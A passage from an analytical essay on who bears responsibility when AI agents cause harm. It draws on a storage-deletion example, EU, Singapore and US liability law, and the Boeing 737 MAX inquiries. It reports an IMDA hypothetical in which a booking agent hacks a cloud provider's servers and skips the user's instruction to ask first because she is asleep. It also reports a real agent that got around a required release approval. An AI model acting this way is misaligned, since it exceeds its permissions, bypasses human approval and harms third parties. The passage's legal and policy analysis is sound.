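The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, assigns duties by role. Gardhouse and colleagues examine three of these roles: the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the system built on it, and the organization that puts the system to work (the deployer). They argue that the Act is written on the unstated assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the human parties have clearly separate roles. These assumptions are a better fit for a program that scores job applications than for an agent that plans its own steps and uses other companies' tools.

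The case of the seven copies shows how tracking the total number of deletions can be left out of every party's role. The model's provider knows in general what the model can do, but does not know about this database. The system's provider knows that the agent sends a separate request for each deletion, but not that this customer's repair program needs three copies. The deployer could find out that the program needs three copies, but may not realize that the agent splits its plans into separate requests. Gardhouse and colleagues say that agents worsen existing differences in what the parties know. Each party could do what its role requires without anyone counting the total deletions for the company.

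The Act relies partly on disclosure from providers to deployers. In the example, the system's provider might state in its documentation that the agent requests approval for individual operations. That statement would be accurate, but it would help only if someone at the company read it, thought about the repair program and had the authority to change the approval form. Disclosure doesn't appoint an owner to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that duties based on disclosure do not adequately address fragmented responsibility.

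Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that tidies a retailer's storage would probably not be high-risk. For systems that are, the EU has postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type. A deployer that wants someone to be responsible for the combined outcome before then can name an owner itself.

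### The seven copies with an owner

Suppose the storage company names its head of storage as owner, and its chief operating officer confirms in writing that she may stop the agent. She sets the limit at three copies, and the agent then submits its plan to delete six.

The software calculates that deleting six of the seven copies would leave one, and sends the plan to the head of storage instead of the managers. She can see that deleting four copies saves $2,000 and leaves repair possible, while deleting six saves $3,000 but adds an expected loss of $100,000, given the earlier 1 in 100 chance of a fault. No manager could make this comparison from their own request. She rejects the plan and permits four deletions.

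The limit still works if the agent has no plan to submit and chooses each step as it goes. Four managers approve four deletions, and the software blocks the fifth because *c* − *p* would fall to 2. The agent must then ask the owner. If she refuses, the company pays for two extra copies and keeps its data. If she approves and a fault follows, she can't say that she saw only one redundant copy, and she is more to blame than any of the six managers was in the original case.

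The case is harder if the owner's limit goes out of date. Suppose engineers update the repair program so that it now needs four copies. The count is correct and the agent respects the limit, but only three copies remain, and a fault destroys the data. Whether the owner is to blame depends on whether she had reason to know about the change. If the engineers sent her a notice and she ignored it, she neglected her duty to check that the arrangement still worked. If they told nobody, she has a good excuse, and the inquiry turns to them. Naming an owner gives investigators a place to start, though they may find that someone else is to blame.

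### Who should be the owner

Several people could have been the owner, but each would have lacked something. The requester is the finance manager who asked for lower storage costs. The process owner is the head of storage, who runs the procedure the agent uses.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the total | Authority to stop the plan | Means to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Knows the purpose, but probably not the minimum | Can withdraw the request | Very little |
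| Process owner | Best placed to know the count and the minimum | Only what the company gives her | Very little |
| Executive | Depends on reports from others | Broad | Some, but far less than the loss |
| Deployer (the company itself) | Scattered among its employees | Complete, but exercised through people | The most, perhaps with insurance |

The requester wanted the result and the agent is working for her, but naming her as the owner would create a conflict of interest. Her success depends on the savings, so she would be in the same position as the agency that both promoted drilling and regulated it. The head of storage would have the same conflict if her bonus depends on the storage bill, and the company should then change the bonus or choose someone else.

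An executive has the authority but may own forty plans at once. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of "span of control" from management research and use it to mean the number of agents one person can oversee reliably without becoming exhausted. That number depends on the work and falls when errors have serious consequences. An executive who receives forty weekly summaries may know less about the copies than a manager who approved one deletion.

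The company is the obvious party to pay, and naming it as the deployer establishes who is answerable for the agent. But it can't be the only owner, because someone has to check the count on a given day, and nobody at the company will do that unless it is part of their job.

The most workable arrangement is probably to divide responsibility among three parties. The process owner becomes the outcome owner and monitors the total. The executive gives her the authority to stop the agent and is accountable for whether she can actually use it. The deployer accepts liability. Several people again share responsibility for one outcome, but each has a different duty and can check whether the others have done theirs. The company must not give the head of storage the title of outcome owner without access to the total or the power to stop the agent, since she would then be there mainly to absorb the blame,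 a position researchers call a moral crumple zone.

Naming one owner in advance suits a company better than a small deployer. A self-employed designer who lets an agent manage her clients' files is already the requester, process owner, executive and deployer, so naming her the owner changes nothing. She has complete authority, but she may not understand how the agent works and could not pay for a large loss. She would gain more from a supplier that shows her the total and accepts liability at a firebreak.

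### More than one owner

A large company needs many outcome owners, and their outcomes may overlap. Suppose the head of storage owns the number of database copies and the head of security owns the encryption keys needed to read them. A security agent removes old keys, within the limits its owner set. Three copies of the database remain, but none can be read, even though both owners watched their totals and the totals were acceptable.

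Thompson anticipates a version of this difficulty. For overseers with equal standing, an arrangement he calls horizontal oversight, he recommends regular consultation, joint meetings, and a rule about whose decision takes priority in a conflict. For the database, that rule could be that neither agent may take an irreversible step affecting customer records until both owners have accepted the combined state. This would have prevented the loss only if somebody had noticed beforehand that copies and keys affect the same thing.

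The company could instead put one senior person above both owners. Thompson is wary of such vertical oversight because each level tends to repeat the work of the level below, and the question of who oversees the overseer always remains. He thinks it can work if the higher level has a different job. His example is a proposal made after the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks had been choosing and paying the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave poor ratings could expect to lose clients. Under an amendment that the US Senate adopted but Congress dropped from the final law, an independent board would have chosen the agency for each new issue of asset-based bonds, without reviewing the ratings.

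By analogy, the senior person at the storage company would check that every long-running plan has an owner, that the owner can see the total and stop the agent, and that nobody who profits from the plan chose the owner. She would not recount the copies. Someone would still have to appoint her, so the regress remains, but there are far fewer appointments to examine than approvals. She would also be well placed to notice that the storage and security agents were both working on the customer records.

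## The view that someone should pay without proof of fault

An outcome owner can keep count of the copies, but her salary will not cover a $10 million loss. Suppose that she, the six managers and the engineers were all careful, and the storage company lost the data anyway. They would all have good excuses, but those excuses would not compensate the customers for their lost records.

On the fifth view, someone should compensate the customers without proof of who was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. One argument for it is that customers lose the same amount whether or not an approver was at fault, and the company that profited from the agent can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customers can.

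The other argument is deterrence, which works even on a company whose staff are careful. In the earlier figures, deleting six copies saves $3,000 but has an expected cost of $100,000. If customers who suffer the loss can recover it only by proving carelessness, and the company expects to convince a court that its managers were careful, it can keep the $3,000 and has little financial reason to count copies. If the company must pay regardless of fault, it bears the $100,000 expected cost itself and will probably start counting copies.

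### Faultless responsibility

The philosopher Luciano Floridi developed a moral counterpart of this rule in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016). The paper concerns "distributed moral actions", good or bad results that arise from interactions that are each morally neutral. Floridi proposes that every person, program or team that causally contributed to such a result is fully responsible for it, regardless of intent, unless there is a good reason to exempt them.

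Besides strict liability, Floridi borrows the ideas of back propagation and common knowledge. In back propagation, an error in a network's output is passed back through the network to adjust the nodes that produced it. With common knowledge, everyone knows the rule, knows that the others know it, and so on, which gives each person a reason to look beyond their own step.

At the storage company, the network includes the six managers, the designer of the approval form, whoever chose the repair program, and the agent. Braham and van Hees would first ask whether each person had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing. Floridi doesn't need to know this, because he mainly wants the network to behave better next time.

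His proposal is less useful to a customer with a bill. If a dozen nodes are each fully responsible, she still doesn't know which one owes her money, and one of them is a program that owns nothing. The appeal to common knowledge also fails for the managers who received separate requests, because people who don't know they belong to a network have no reason to monitor it. Strict liability in law is narrower. It requires a few parties that can pay to do so, without a finding that they did anything wrong.

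### The midnight booking

IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) examines a case in which everyone may have been careful. It reports the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company employees, who met between March and May 2026 to discuss civil liability, mainly under Singapore law.

In the hypothetical, company Y sells a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Y built it from one firm's model and another firm's browser tool. Y says in its terms that the agent may sometimes act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice uses the agent for everyday errands. She gives it a link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

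One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open her document and hacks into Z's servers to get the data. This prolongs the outage and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent says that the hack is a high-impact step it would normally ask about, but that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

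The group also heard about a real agent that had fixed a software bug but needed the head of engineering to authorize the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval.

The storage agent had permission for every step it took, whereas Alice's agent skipped the one permission that mattered. This difference is not very important to the people who lost money.

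### The claim in negligence

To win in negligence, Z and the other victims must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. The group generally agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable, but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty. Y had no dealings with the people whose documents Z stored, and a duty to them comes close to a duty to the whole world.

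To assess breach, the group asked what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and told others where that training was unreliable. Y could have tested the agent and given users ways to supervise it. The browser tool correctly clicked where the model told it to. Alice had written a sensible safeguard into her instructions. She could also have watched the agent work, but if she had to stay up until midnight to do that, she might as well have made the booking herself. The hypothetical assumes that Z's security met industry standards. A court could quite possibly find that nobody breached a duty.

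Causation is also hard to establish. The agent's reasoning suggests that it knew about Alice's instruction and disregarded it. If so, better wording would not have helped. But IMDA cautions that such written reasoning does not always accurately reflect what produced an action.

Courts generally decide whether harm is too remote by asking whether that type of harm was foreseeable, regardless of how it happened. A firm that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other users' accounts, but it should expect that the agent might lose people money. On this approach, a bizarre sequence of events is no defence. Still, a hack is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes, and the type of harm can be hard to separate from how it happened.

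Some members suggested that because everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, unexpected outcomes are foreseeable. But "something unexpected" is not a type of harm. If it counted as one, the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing, and negligence would lose one of its main limits.

The majority thought existing law, including contract and negligence, could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Members broadly accepted that victims would struggle to prove their claims, but disagreed about how new that problem is. Some pointed out that courts already handle complicated evidence and can divide blame between parties. Others thought agents were different, because a victim might have to find the fault in a model's training data, which the developer keeps secret.

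The group left open who should bear a loss if every party took proper precautions and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under negligence, the victim may have to bear it. The group regarded this as a policy choice that might depend on factors such as how clear the warnings were, who benefits from the agent, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent.

### The same loss under strict liability

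Under strict liability, the victims would not have to show that Y or the developer was careless. They would still have to show that the agent caused their losses and, under most product-liability laws, that it was defective. The group considered making several parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, liable from the outset. The victims could claim from any of them, and those parties would then argue over their shares. Y's testing would affect how much Y finally pays, but not whether the victims receive anything.

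Members disagreed about whether liability without proof of fault suits AI agents. Supporters expected faster compensation, and thought firms would build better safeguards and limit what their agents could do. Opponents feared open-ended claims and careless users. Members also discussed an analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land may have to pay if it escapes, even without negligence. Some members found the analogy useful for thinking about an agent that departs from its instructions, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. The analogy suits Alice's agent better than the storage agent, which did what six managers had approved.

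The paper does not report how many members took each side. A headcount would not settle much, because the group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta but nobody listed as representing a consumer organization.

### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose the victims lose $1 million, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to Y, 40% to the model developer and 10% to the toolmaker. Y is a small company with only $100,000.

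If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victims lose the $400,000 that Y cannot pay. If it is joint and several, they can claim the full $1 million from any one defendant. They would choose the developer, which can then try to recover the other two defendants' shares from them. Some legal systems leave the missing $400,000 with the developer, while others let the court divide it between the solvent defendants in proportion to their shares, here four to one.

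| Who finally bears the loss | Several | Joint and several, developer absorbs the shortfall | Joint and several, solvent defendants split it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Model developer | $400,000 | $800,000 | $720,000 |
| Toolmaker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Victims | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk of Y's insolvency from the victims to the other firms. This is hard on the toolmaker, whose tool worked properly. But those firms chose to do business in the same chain as Y and could have checked its finances, whereas the victims had never heard of Y.

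Arguments over shares can take years, so the group discussed a pay-first, recover-later scheme, in which the law names one party to compensate the victims at once and leaves it to pursue the others. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), state health entities in Denmark, Iceland and France already do something similar for health products, paying consumers' claims and then seeking the money from manufacturers. The party that pays first must have enough money. Y dealt with Alice directly and is easy to identify, but if it paid first, $900,000 would remain unpaid.

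Compulsory insurance, which many countries require for cars, would make Y a more plausible choice. Suppose there are 1,000 such providers, and each year two of them cause a loss of $1 million each. Cover would cost each provider $2,000 a year, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer could charge more for agents with wide access to other people's systems, which would preserve some of the deterrent. But insurers set prices from past losses, which are a poor guide to behaviour that nobody foresaw. Thousands of products may also rely on one model, so a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

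IMDA's group left insurance for future work, but Italy has gone further. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that, under a decree in force since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system can sue the liability insurer directly. They also benefit from a presumption of causation, which the defendant can rebut.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985, which continue to govern older products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, even if it is provided as a cloud service, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand is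 also liable.

A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence. In Germany, judges can also order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not parties to the case. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that the presumption does not apply if one of these third parties refuses. Germany published its implementing law on October 27. Other countries are slower, and Spain was still at an early stage of implementation in late October.

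Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), these include medically recognized psychological harm and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant did not use exclusively for work. They do not include money that an agent simply loses, as ActuIA stresses.

The directive would probably compensate almost nobody in the midnight booking case. Z could not claim because it is a company. The other victims probably could not claim because they lost money to identity thieves, and the agent exposed their documents without destroying them. The storage company could not claim for its customer database either, although a customer whose family photographs disappeared with it might be able to.

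That customer would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning roughly that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. This should be easy to show for an agent that hacks a server to book a class. It is harder for the storage agent, because the supplier will say that the agent asked a human before every deletion. The customer's best answer is that an agent which checks each deletion against the original seven copies is badly designed, no matter who approves the requests. If a court agrees, the supplier cannot use the six careful approvals to argue that the agent was not defective.

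The EU also considered a separate AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed strict liability for defective software, but its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the law has not changed.

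### California and Congress

California's AB 316, which came into force on January 1, 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The law is narrower than strict liability because the claimant still needs a ground for the claim, such as negligence. The storage company could not argue that its agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that its managers had been careful.

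The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would also base liability on fault, despite Hawley's slogan "if you break it, you pay for it". MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable, criminally as well as civilly, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

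Under those rules, Z might have a claim against the developer of Alice's agent but would have to argue about what safeguards were reasonable, much as in negligence. The storage company's customers would have no claim, because nobody hacked anything. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, comes closer to the view in this section. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the bill as creating a federal product-liability claim for harm caused by AI systems.

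The Accountability Act was still a bill on November 9, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that month's midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

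### Contracts that move the bill

Companies are deciding between themselves who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Some American banks also hold customers liable if they let outside agents into their accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

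A contract ordinarily binds only its parties. Z never agreed to Y's terms, so they cannot stop Z from suing Y, although IMDA's group thought that such disclaimers might affect whether Y owed a duty of care at all. Contracts matter more when the defendants divide the damages among themselves. Suppose a retailer uses an agent that causes outsiders a $1 million loss, and a court would assign 60% of it to the retailer and 40% to the agent's developer. If the retailer pays the victims and its contract makes it solely responsible, it may be unable to recover the developer's $400,000. The victims are then compensated, but the developer, which had the most control over how the agent behaves, has lost much of its financial reason to improve it.

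A large retailer may be able to negotiate a better contract, but Alice can only accept Y's terms or go without the agent. The group worried that every firm in a chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts some of these disclaimers, and the European directive does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to an injured person. Neither does much to help a small business that loses money after signing a provider's standard terms.

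### Limits on the bill

The most common objection to strict liability is that the damages could be unlimited. A defective kettle injures the people near it, but an agent with internet access can harm people its maker and user have never heard of. A small firm that might owe $50 million for one mistake may decide not to sell agents.

IMDA's group considered several limits, including restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only harm within a set number of "hops" from the agent. A one-hop limit might cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the people whose documents then became public. These limits would make the risk easier to insure, but they would leave victims with part of the loss. Under a $200,000 cap, the victims of a $1 million loss would bear $800,000 of it. A cap also weakens deterrence, because the firm would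 have no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

### Care by users and firms

Another objection is that people take less care when somebody else pays. If Y pays for everything, Alice may stop telling the agent to ask first. A court could discourage this by reducing the compensation of a careless user who was hurt, or by making her pay part of the damages if she harmed others. In the hypothetical, however, Alice took care and it made no difference. Most of the useful precautions were available to the companies, so users taking less care seems a fairly small drawback here. It would matter more if the user were an expert who switched off the agent's safeguards.

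Opponents in the group also complained that strict liability treats a firm that invested in testing the same as one that did not. Both firms would owe victims the same compensation after an accident, but a careful firm should have fewer accidents. Suppose a $10,000 test reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%. The firm saves $20,000 a year in expected compensation, so the test is worth buying even if no court would have called skipping it careless. Strict liability can therefore encourage precautions a judge would not have thought to require, provided the firm has some idea of the risk.

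### Chains with several providers

Strict liability is hardest to apply when one company's agent delegates a task to another's. In Srinivasan's hypothetical, company X's agent gives a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and their interaction causes harm. No human chose that combination. Product-liability law has a doctrine for components, but it rests on the assumption that somebody selected the parts before selling the product. Here, an agent selected them while it was working. AB 316 doesn't determine how the three companies should divide the loss either.

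There may also be no defective product. If three storage providers' agents each correctly delete two of a retailer's seven copies, every agent may have done exactly what its supplier promised. European courts can consider the risks of connecting a product to others when they decide whether it is defective, but someone must still show which product should have allowed for the combination. A broader rule that based liability only on causing the harm would avoid that problem, but it would make each provider liable for agents that it did not build and could not inspect.

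Srinivasan suggests three ways to allocate the loss: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is primarily responsible. Proportional shares would bring back most of the disputes that strict liability is supposed to avoid. Joint and several liability would protect victims if they could identify at least one solvent company in the chain. The presumption would give victims one company to start with and put pressure on the company whose agent decides which others to use.

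All three still depend on records of which agents took part. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Without one, a victim might have an undisputed right to compensation but not know which companies to claim it from.

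## Could anyone have seen the total? What case investigations found

With a log at every handoff, investigators can add up the changes after a loss. The five views depend partly on whether anyone could have added them up beforehand, because that determines how good an excuse ignorance is. The example of the seven copies can't settle this, because we can invent any facts about who knew what. The flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better test, since several official inquiries have reconstructed who approved the changes to it and what those people knew.

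### How the software's authority grew

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

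According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

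*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, says the stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, one activation would end after about 2 seconds under the old limit and about 9 seconds under the new one. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognize and counter an unwanted activation within four seconds. The stabilizer would already have stopped by then under the old limit, so the result depended much more on the pilot's speed under the new one.

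MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it, and on the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times. An earlier version, on a US Air Force tanker, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and used at least two sensors. The MAX has two of these sensors, but its MCAS relied on one at a time. The larger movement, wider range of speeds, repeated activation and reliance on a single sensor were separate design features, and the danger came from combining all four.

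### Who approved what

On March 30, 2016, Boeing engineers presented the redesign to senior leaders of the MAX program. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it. At 11:16 that morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask whether he could remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual and training material. The official who answered agreed, not knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

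Boeing had a reason to say little about MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," one of them wrote in a company database. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, accepted the plan.

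Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators as new, told them it now worked at low speeds, and let FAA staff observe the expanded version during flight tests. The committee accepts that some of this information reached the FAA. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion.

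Some Boeing engineers came close to seeing the problem. In December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The following June, after a test flight in which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's corrections, the same engineer asked colleagues to look into the repeated activation. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third was told that the repeated activation was probably not a safety matter, although a pilot might "over time" end up with the stabilizer far out of position. On June 22, participants in a review meeting concluded that other systems would react to a sensor failure and that MCAS needed no redesign to address it.

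| Who decided | What they accepted | What they could see | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program leaders, March 2016 | The larger and wider-ranging MCAS | A presentation on behaviour near a stall | In Teal's case, a full understanding of MCAS, according to the committee |
| FAA official, March 2016 | Removing MCAS from the manual | A request that placed MCAS far outside normal flight | The redesign approved that morning |
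| Boeing review meeting, June 2016 | No redesign for a faulty sensor | The test-flight problem and the possibility of a sensor fault | A test of how pilots would cope with all the resulting alarms at once |
| FAA engineers, 2016–17 | Leaving the final safety documents to Boeing | Descriptions scattered over several documents | Boeing's simulator result for a slow pilot |

The simulator result in the last row dates from November 2012. One Boeing test pilot dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing cited the result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received the document, but Boeing could find no record that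 anyone had shared it with the FAA.

The engineer who reported the test had asked whether pilots who were trained on MCAS, or knew about it, would react quickly enough. Less than four years later, Boeing got permission to leave MCAS out of the training. Boeing thought pilots would treat an unwanted activation as an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which they already knew how to handle. Unless that assumption holds, the two decisions conflict in the same way as the six deletions.

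### Why no review covered the whole aircraft

The FAA certified the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that each changed part, and any part the change affects, complies with the regulations, but it does not have to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process and that it worked well for separate changes but did not deal adequately with "cumulative effects".

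The sensor is the clearest example. It was the same sensor as on the previous 737 and adding MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review, even though it could greatly affect MCAS. The team recommended that the FAA extend its reviews to parts that affect a change, as well as parts the change affects.

Nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing divided the analysis among several documents and reused parts of the previous model's assessment. It also assumed only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. Under that assumption, MCAS could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the required limit of 1 in 10 million. The international team thought Boeing had misused the 1 in 1,000 figure, which FAA guidance provides for choosing flight tests. Reviewers of the whole system might also have asked whether the figure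 still suited software that now worked at low speeds.

The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing before certification. In January 2017, the agency rejected a draft of one assessment because the draft needed corrections, and in the same response let Boeing approve the corrected version. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organization had about 1,500 people. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, none specifically on MCAS.

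The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification. In a draft it never finalized, it noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but found no breach of the rules.

Some people were better placed than others to see the total. The FAA official who agreed to change the manual had little chance of seeing it. The facts were available inside Boeing, and one engineer had raised two of the most important ones within six months, but no company procedure required anyone to consider them together.

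### Judging approvers after the crash

The House committee's staff picked these emails out of an estimated 600,000 pages of records, after the crashes had shown them what to look for. In hindsight the emails look damning, and the committee calls one engineer's question "remarkably prophetic" and another concern "incredibly prescient". But engineers on a new aircraft routinely ask about possible failures, and most of the answers are right. To judge how alarming the question about the sensor was in 2015, we would need to know how many similar questions revealed no problem, and the committee does not give that number. Also, the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and they had their own reasons to present a clear story of failure.

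Hindsight measurably affects judgments of this kind. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought it should. Others had the same information about the risk but were also told that a flood had happened, and more than half of them thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

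The international team was fairly open about this problem. It described its review as "event-driven" and said that it did not mean to invalidate reviews by American, European and Canadian regulators before the crashes. Those regulators did not know which of the aircraft's many systems would fail when they looked at how Boeing developed it.

Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight, however. Boeing's engineers wrote the word "catastrophic" six years before anyone died. After the first crash, investigators quickly identified MCAS as a major factor, and an FAA risk analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash. Because the FAA had already estimated the total risk, whoever decided to keep it flying has a much weaker excuse than the people who approved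 the redesign in 2016.

### How the attempts to assign responsibility ended

Forkner is the only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against the company also concerned what the FAA had been told, not whether the design was safe, so the approvals of March 2016 were never on trial. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Prosecutors said in the agreement that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

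In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal. The delay helped Boeing, which was now free to dispute the charge (Fortune, 2025). The two sides negotiated for six months and dropped the guilty plea. The Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*, dates the resulting non-prosecution agreement to May 29, 2025.

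Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. According to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*, $444.5 million goes to a fund for the crash victims, or about $1.28 million for each person who died. Another $243.6 million is a fine. The remaining $455 million or so, roughly two-fifths of the total, goes to Boeing's own safety, quality and compliance programs. Boeing may also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, as Fortune (2025) reported when the judge dismissed the charge on November 6.

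O'Connor dismissed the case reluctantly. He agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but thought he had no power to refuse. According to Texas Lawbook, he called the government's worry about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had already signed an admission of every element of the crime. The families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the department had not violated their rights under the federal law on crime victims. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the law does not give victims an unlimited right to appeal when a court dismisses a prosecution.

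The aircraft and the law changed more than the people did. The FAA's review of the MAX's return to service lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The software now compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots have to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command.

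### Three AI incidents

The best-known accidents with AI coding agents are easier to follow than the MAX, and they are mostly accidents of a different kind.

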